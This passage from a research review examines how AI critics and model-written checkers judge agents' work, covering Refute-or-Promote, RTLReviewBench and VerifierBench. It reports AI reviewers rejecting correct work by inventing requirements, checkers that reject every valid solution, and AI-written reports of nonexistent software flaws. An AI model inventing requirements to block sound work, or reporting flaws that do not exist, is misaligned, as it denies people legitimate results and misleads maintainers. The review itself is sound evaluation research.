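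The usual version of the method failed badly because it treats repeated votes as independent. On the balanced half of the test, which had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten votes carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Across 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set, the method's 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from human labels. When Zhang and Martinez added a term for the correlation between votes, the intervals on the balanced set contained that value 90% of the time. The method still requires a judge that accepts correct items more often than failed ones, and it works well only when the difference is large. When the difference was small, adding some human labels improved the estimate of the overall success rate but didn't help identify which items had failed.

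## Whether an objection must be tested before it counts

The error rates so far combine rejections where the critic ran the code and saw it fail with those where it only argued that the code would fail. Some methods count an objection without testing it, on the assumption that a critic determined to find fault will notice what an ordinary reviewer overlooks. Pessimistic verification, for example, rejects a proof if even one error is reported. The opposing view is that a language model can write a plausible objection to sound work as easily as a plausible account of failed work. If so, only an external check, such as running the program, can distinguish a real fault from an invented one.

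Insisting on a test has a price too, because it lets failed work through whenever the critic can't demonstrate the fault.

### Refute-or-Promote

Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, argues for testing, based on a 31-day search for defects in security software, compilers and the C++ language standard. Software projects now receive many convincing AI-written reports of flaws that don't exist. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of flaws after AI-written ones reduced the share they could confirm to below 5%.

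The work being judged here is a report that accuses software of having a flaw, so the two errors have different meanings. Accepting a bad report amounts to wrongly rejecting the software, while rejecting a sound report leaves a real flaw in place. The skeptical reviewers attack the accusation, so they have the same role as the defence lawyer in OBJECTION.

Several agents first search different parts of the code for possible flaws. Each claim then goes through four stages.

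- **Stage A.** One agent argues that the flaw is real, and two have orders to disprove it. These two see only the claim, so that the advocate's reasoning can't sway them. The claim survives if neither finds a refutation in the code and the advocate has a plausible way to exploit the flaw.
- **Stage B.** Two advocates face three opponents. One opponent gets a full summary of the case, one gets only the claim, and a stronger model gets selected parts of the summary.
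- **Stage C.** An agent tries to reproduce the flaw by running the software. A claim with a strong argument but no reproduction can continue provisionally, with a flag.
- **Stage D.** A model from another family gets a short summary and a few places to start reading, then criticises the claim independently. It may catch errors that models with similar training share.

Reviewers rejected about 135 of roughly 171 security claims (79%), leaving about 36. In two campaigns that used the finished procedure, they rejected 25 of 30. Four of the surviving claims received identifiers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and another eight led to security fixes. The reported total of more than 36 outcomes also includes over 20 defects in standards documents and three compiler bugs, most of which were not among the 171 claims. Only about a third of the surviving security claims therefore seem to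 have a listed outcome.

Most of the kills came from argument. Stage A removed about 63% of the claims and Stage B about 42% of the rest, together roughly 134 of the 135 kills. That leaves almost none for the test and the outside critic, although Agarwal credits the outside critic alone with about five. The split is rough because Agarwal assigned kills to stages afterwards, across campaigns with different procedures. Agarwal also didn't measure how many of the killed claims were true.

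### The flaw in OpenSSL that did not exist

The procedure came out of a failure in the first campaign against OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Agarwal deployed more than 80 agents, and they reported a *padding oracle*, a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered copies and watching how the software responds. The attack works only if the software reacts differently when an altered copy decrypts into correctly formatted data.

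Ten dedicated reviewers, including a stronger model acting as arbiter, all confirmed the flaw. Agarwal says elsewhere that all 80 or more agents endorsed it, but the detailed account describes only these ten as confirming it. Another agent, starting with a fresh context, then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with wrong keys returned identical values, so an attacker would learn nothing from them.

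The reviewers all assumed that correct formatting meant the software had recovered the message's real key, but this is true only of the original message. An altered copy with correct formatting yields a wrong key, which fails a later check, so the copy looks the same as a badly formatted one.

This case shows that confident adversarial review can fail completely, but not that Agarwal's later stages would have failed too, because the campaign came before them. The agent that ran the test also had a fresh context, which sometimes helps even without a test. In another campaign, three agents misread the byte order in the same specification, and a stronger model that had not seen their reasoning corrected the mistake.

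An objection can be as wrong as the claim it disputes. Reviewers unanimously rejected a reported flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because they believed, without testing it, that an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes to trigger the flaw. Another agent, assigned to make the attack work, triggered it with a 4.8-kilobyte file, and the flaw received a public identifier.

A test can also mislead. A demonstration program for the wolfSSL library seemed to confirm a leak, but it had detected a secret value that it computed itself. Agarwal then required such programs to measure the target's behaviour rather than their own.

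Reviewers can check a claim without running anything. In the work on the C++ standard, they rejected four false reports, one of which concerned a deliberate decision recorded only in a document's change history. They confirmed about 20 of 23 possible defects, so the high rejection rate for security claims is probably due as much to weak claims as to strict reviewers.

Agarwal ran the whole project alone and never removed one part of the procedure to see what changed, so the project can't show how much of the result came from the orders to kill, the restricted context, the second model family or the test.

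### What critics can do without a test

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) shows that untested judgements can be very accurate. Twelve models reviewed 114 matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs, one design at a time, without simulating them. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 3.5% of the faulty designs and rejected 1.8% of the correct ones. Each design was a single module with a written specification, so the reviewer had most of the information it needed.

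Most of the other models were much too strict. The twelve models together rejected correct designs 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct designs. Some rejections came from misreading the rules of the hardware language, and a simulation could have exposed these. Others relied on requirements that were not in the specification, such as a particular way of resetting the circuit. A simulation might not help with those, because a reviewer that invents a requirement may also write it into the test.

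The benchmark's own tests were also sometimes wrong. In six of the original 120 pairs, the "faulty" design was equivalent to the correct one and failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Half of all the apparent false acceptances came from these six pairs, and in those cases the reviewers had been right to accept the design. Mahmud removed the six pairs from the main results.

In mathematics, a critic can back an objection with a counterexample that others can check. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, had Claude Opus 4.8 propose results in economic theory and OpenAI's Codex try to refute them. Codex often objected to standard conventions or raised irrelevant special cases. Its valid objections came with a concrete counterexample or pointed to a specific step that didn't follow, and they overturned three claims. Koren's rule is to treat each objection as a lead and check the algebra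 by hand. This is one project by one person, and Koren warns that its mathematics remains unverified.

### Tests that encode the critic's assumptions

*VerifierBench* suggests that execution alone may not solve the problem. Each of 19 models received the same instructions and environment as an agent doing the task, then wrote a program to check any proposed solution. The benchmark tested these programs on 4,993 hidden solutions to 222 tasks, including unusual but valid solutions and deliberate attempts to cheat.

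Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. Crashes and missing answers account for some of the valid solutions that were not accepted, but most of these were explicitly rejected. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, wrote checkers with a false acceptance rate of about 7% and a false rejection rate of about 35% over all the hidden solutions.

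Checkers rejected valid solutions most often on tasks where solutions can vary most. Across the models, checkers accepted an average of 79% of valid solutions when the task was to make the right tool calls, 40% when it was to change code, and 28% when it was to bring an environment into the right state. In the records of nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task.

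The pairs of checkers below show how this happens. In each pair, the same model wrote both checkers for the same task, but it ran in different agent software each time.

| Task | Why one checker rejected every valid solution | Valid solutions accepted by the other | Invalid solutions rejected by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in Django, a web framework | It banned changes to any file named `__init__.py`, including ordinary source files | 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 |
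| Cancel five bookings | It required the raw text of the calls to be in a format that the task never specified | 7 of 7 | 20 of 20 |
| Exchange a pair of earbuds | It relied on an expected result that the model had never obtained by making the exchange | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 |

The stricter checkers caught no more invalid solutions than the others. In the earbud task, the better checker compared solutions with the state the model had observed after making the correct exchange, so its standard came from the environment rather than a guess.

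### Why the models' own tests missed the problem

The models could test their checkers before submitting them, but these tests often shared the checker's mistake. In the model's tests for the Django task, the checker accepted a correct patch and rejected an incorrect one and an empty one. The correct patch changed a file that the checker allowed, but all four hidden valid patches changed a file that it banned. Testing more correct patches to allowed files would not have revealed the ban.

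Testing the checker on more incorrect patches wouldn't have revealed the invented requirement either. An incorrect patch may break both a real requirement and the invented one, so the checker rejects it correctly but for the wrong reason. Only a correct patch that breaks the invented requirement can reveal the mistake.

Other models submitted their checkers before any complete valid solution had passed. This was true of eight of the 16 faulty checkers that *VerifierBench* examines in detail. One was for a banking task. The model's list of operations an agent could use left out a permitted query about past disputes, and the checker rejected all nine valid solutions. The model's own trial solution also left out the query, but it failed because the model had used up its allowance for running code.

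Exploration and testing shared a limit of 20 executions per task, which the agent used up faster at higher reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the limit on 4 of 127 tasks at low effort and on 77 at high effort. In a second agent program, the number rose from 21 to 98. Overall scores barely changed.

The models weren't told to assume failure, so these results don't measure mandated skepticism. They also concern checkers for all possible solutions, which are harder to write than a test of one specific objection. But they show that when a critic writes a test based on an unfounded belief, a failed test can make an equally unfounded rejection look supported.

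### When a test adds information

Tests of software patches often have the same weakness. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, describes a filter that used model-written tests to choose among patches. Of the patches it accepted, 47.8% were successful, but it discarded 80% of all successful patches. Better tests reduce this loss. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) reports that an earlier filter had a false rejection rate of 59% to 70%, even though it discarded a patch only when all five of its tests failed. The newer tests lowered the rate to between 27% and 52% while raising precision.

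A failed test is therefore an objection that also needs checking. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls a test that fails on new code a "weak" catch, and a "strong" catch only if an independent standard confirms that the code is at fault. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a sample of failing tests in which almost all were false alarms. Some failed only because a method's type had changed between versions of the code.

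Requiring a test can make objections better at separating failed work from correct work. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of failed work and 30% of correct work, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. Suppose also that a good test confirms 70% of the objections to failed work and 5% of the objections to correct work. If only confirmed objections count, the system rejects 56% of failed work and 1.5% of correct work, and d′ rises to about 2.3.

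Suppose the critic builds the test on the same assumption as the objection, so that the test confirms 90% of objections whether or not they are sound. The system then rejects 72% of failed work and 27% of correct work, for a d′ of about 1.2. The test adds nothing because it almost never shows that an objection is false.

Requiring even the good test raises the false acceptance rate from 20% to 44%. If false acceptances and false rejections are equally bad, the requirement helps only when the agent succeeds more than about 46% of the time.

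Before running the test, a critic should therefore say which result would make it withdraw the objection. In the OpenSSL case, identical responses to the two wrong keys would count against the flaw, and the test found identical responses. Evidence can also overturn an objection in BLACKSWAN and in Jin and Chen's filter.

Passing a test doesn't prove that work is correct. In one experiment covered by the patch-correctness review, 22% of one model's patches and 33% of another's failed hidden tests after passing model-written ones. A test that crashes or can't run leaves the objection undecided. How to handle it then depends on the harm at stake, and for a large payment it may be best to ask a person.

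Before a check can reject anything, it should also accept several correct solutions that differ in ways the task allows. For the Django bug, these would include patches to different source files. One correct solution isn't enough, since *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which covers 619 tasks and 82,579 candidate patches, found that tests that gave the right result for the reference fix could still give the wrong result for other patches. *VerifierBench* similarly recommends tracing each condition in a checker back to the task and trying valid solutions that vary that condition, but has not tested whether this advice works.

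Some disputes will remain after a successful test, because a test shows only what a program does, and whether that is a fault depends on what the user asked for. The patch-correctness review cites an audit of patches that behaved differently from the reference fix. Of 77 sampled differences, 22 showed that the patch was incorrect, 4 showed that it was correct, and 51 were uncertain.

### Separating stance from evidence

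None of these studies measures how much a skeptical stance contributes with and without a test. Oh and colleagues compared refuting and confirming questions, but all four versions of their critic could gather evidence. Agarwal changed stance, context and testing at the same time.

An experiment could vary the critic's instructions and its ability to run tests separately. The same model would judge finished work under four conditions, with either neutral instructions or instructions to assume failure, and with or without the ability to run tests. It would judge one correct and one failed attempt at each task. All four critics would have the same budget and acceptance rate, and the agent could not revise its work.

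If the skeptical critic separates the pairs better even without tests, a skeptical stance is valuable in itself. If it does so only with tests, the stance probably helps by directing the search for evidence. If the neutral critic with tests does equally well, the improvement comes from the evidence.

Mahmud's study shows why all four conditions are needed. For three models, moving the explanation before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. An instruction to trace the circuit step by step lowered accuracy by 1 point when the verdict came first, but raised it by about 6 points when the explanation came first. Introducing both changes at once would have made it impossible to separate these effects.

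Giving a new, neutral judge each critic's test results without its arguments would also show how stance helps. If the judge reaches better verdicts from the skeptical critic's results, that critic chose more revealing tests. Otherwise, any advantage must come from how it interpreted the results.

Experts would also need to check a sample of the labels, because a critic that runs tests similar to the hidden tests may agree with the hidden tests even when they are wrong.
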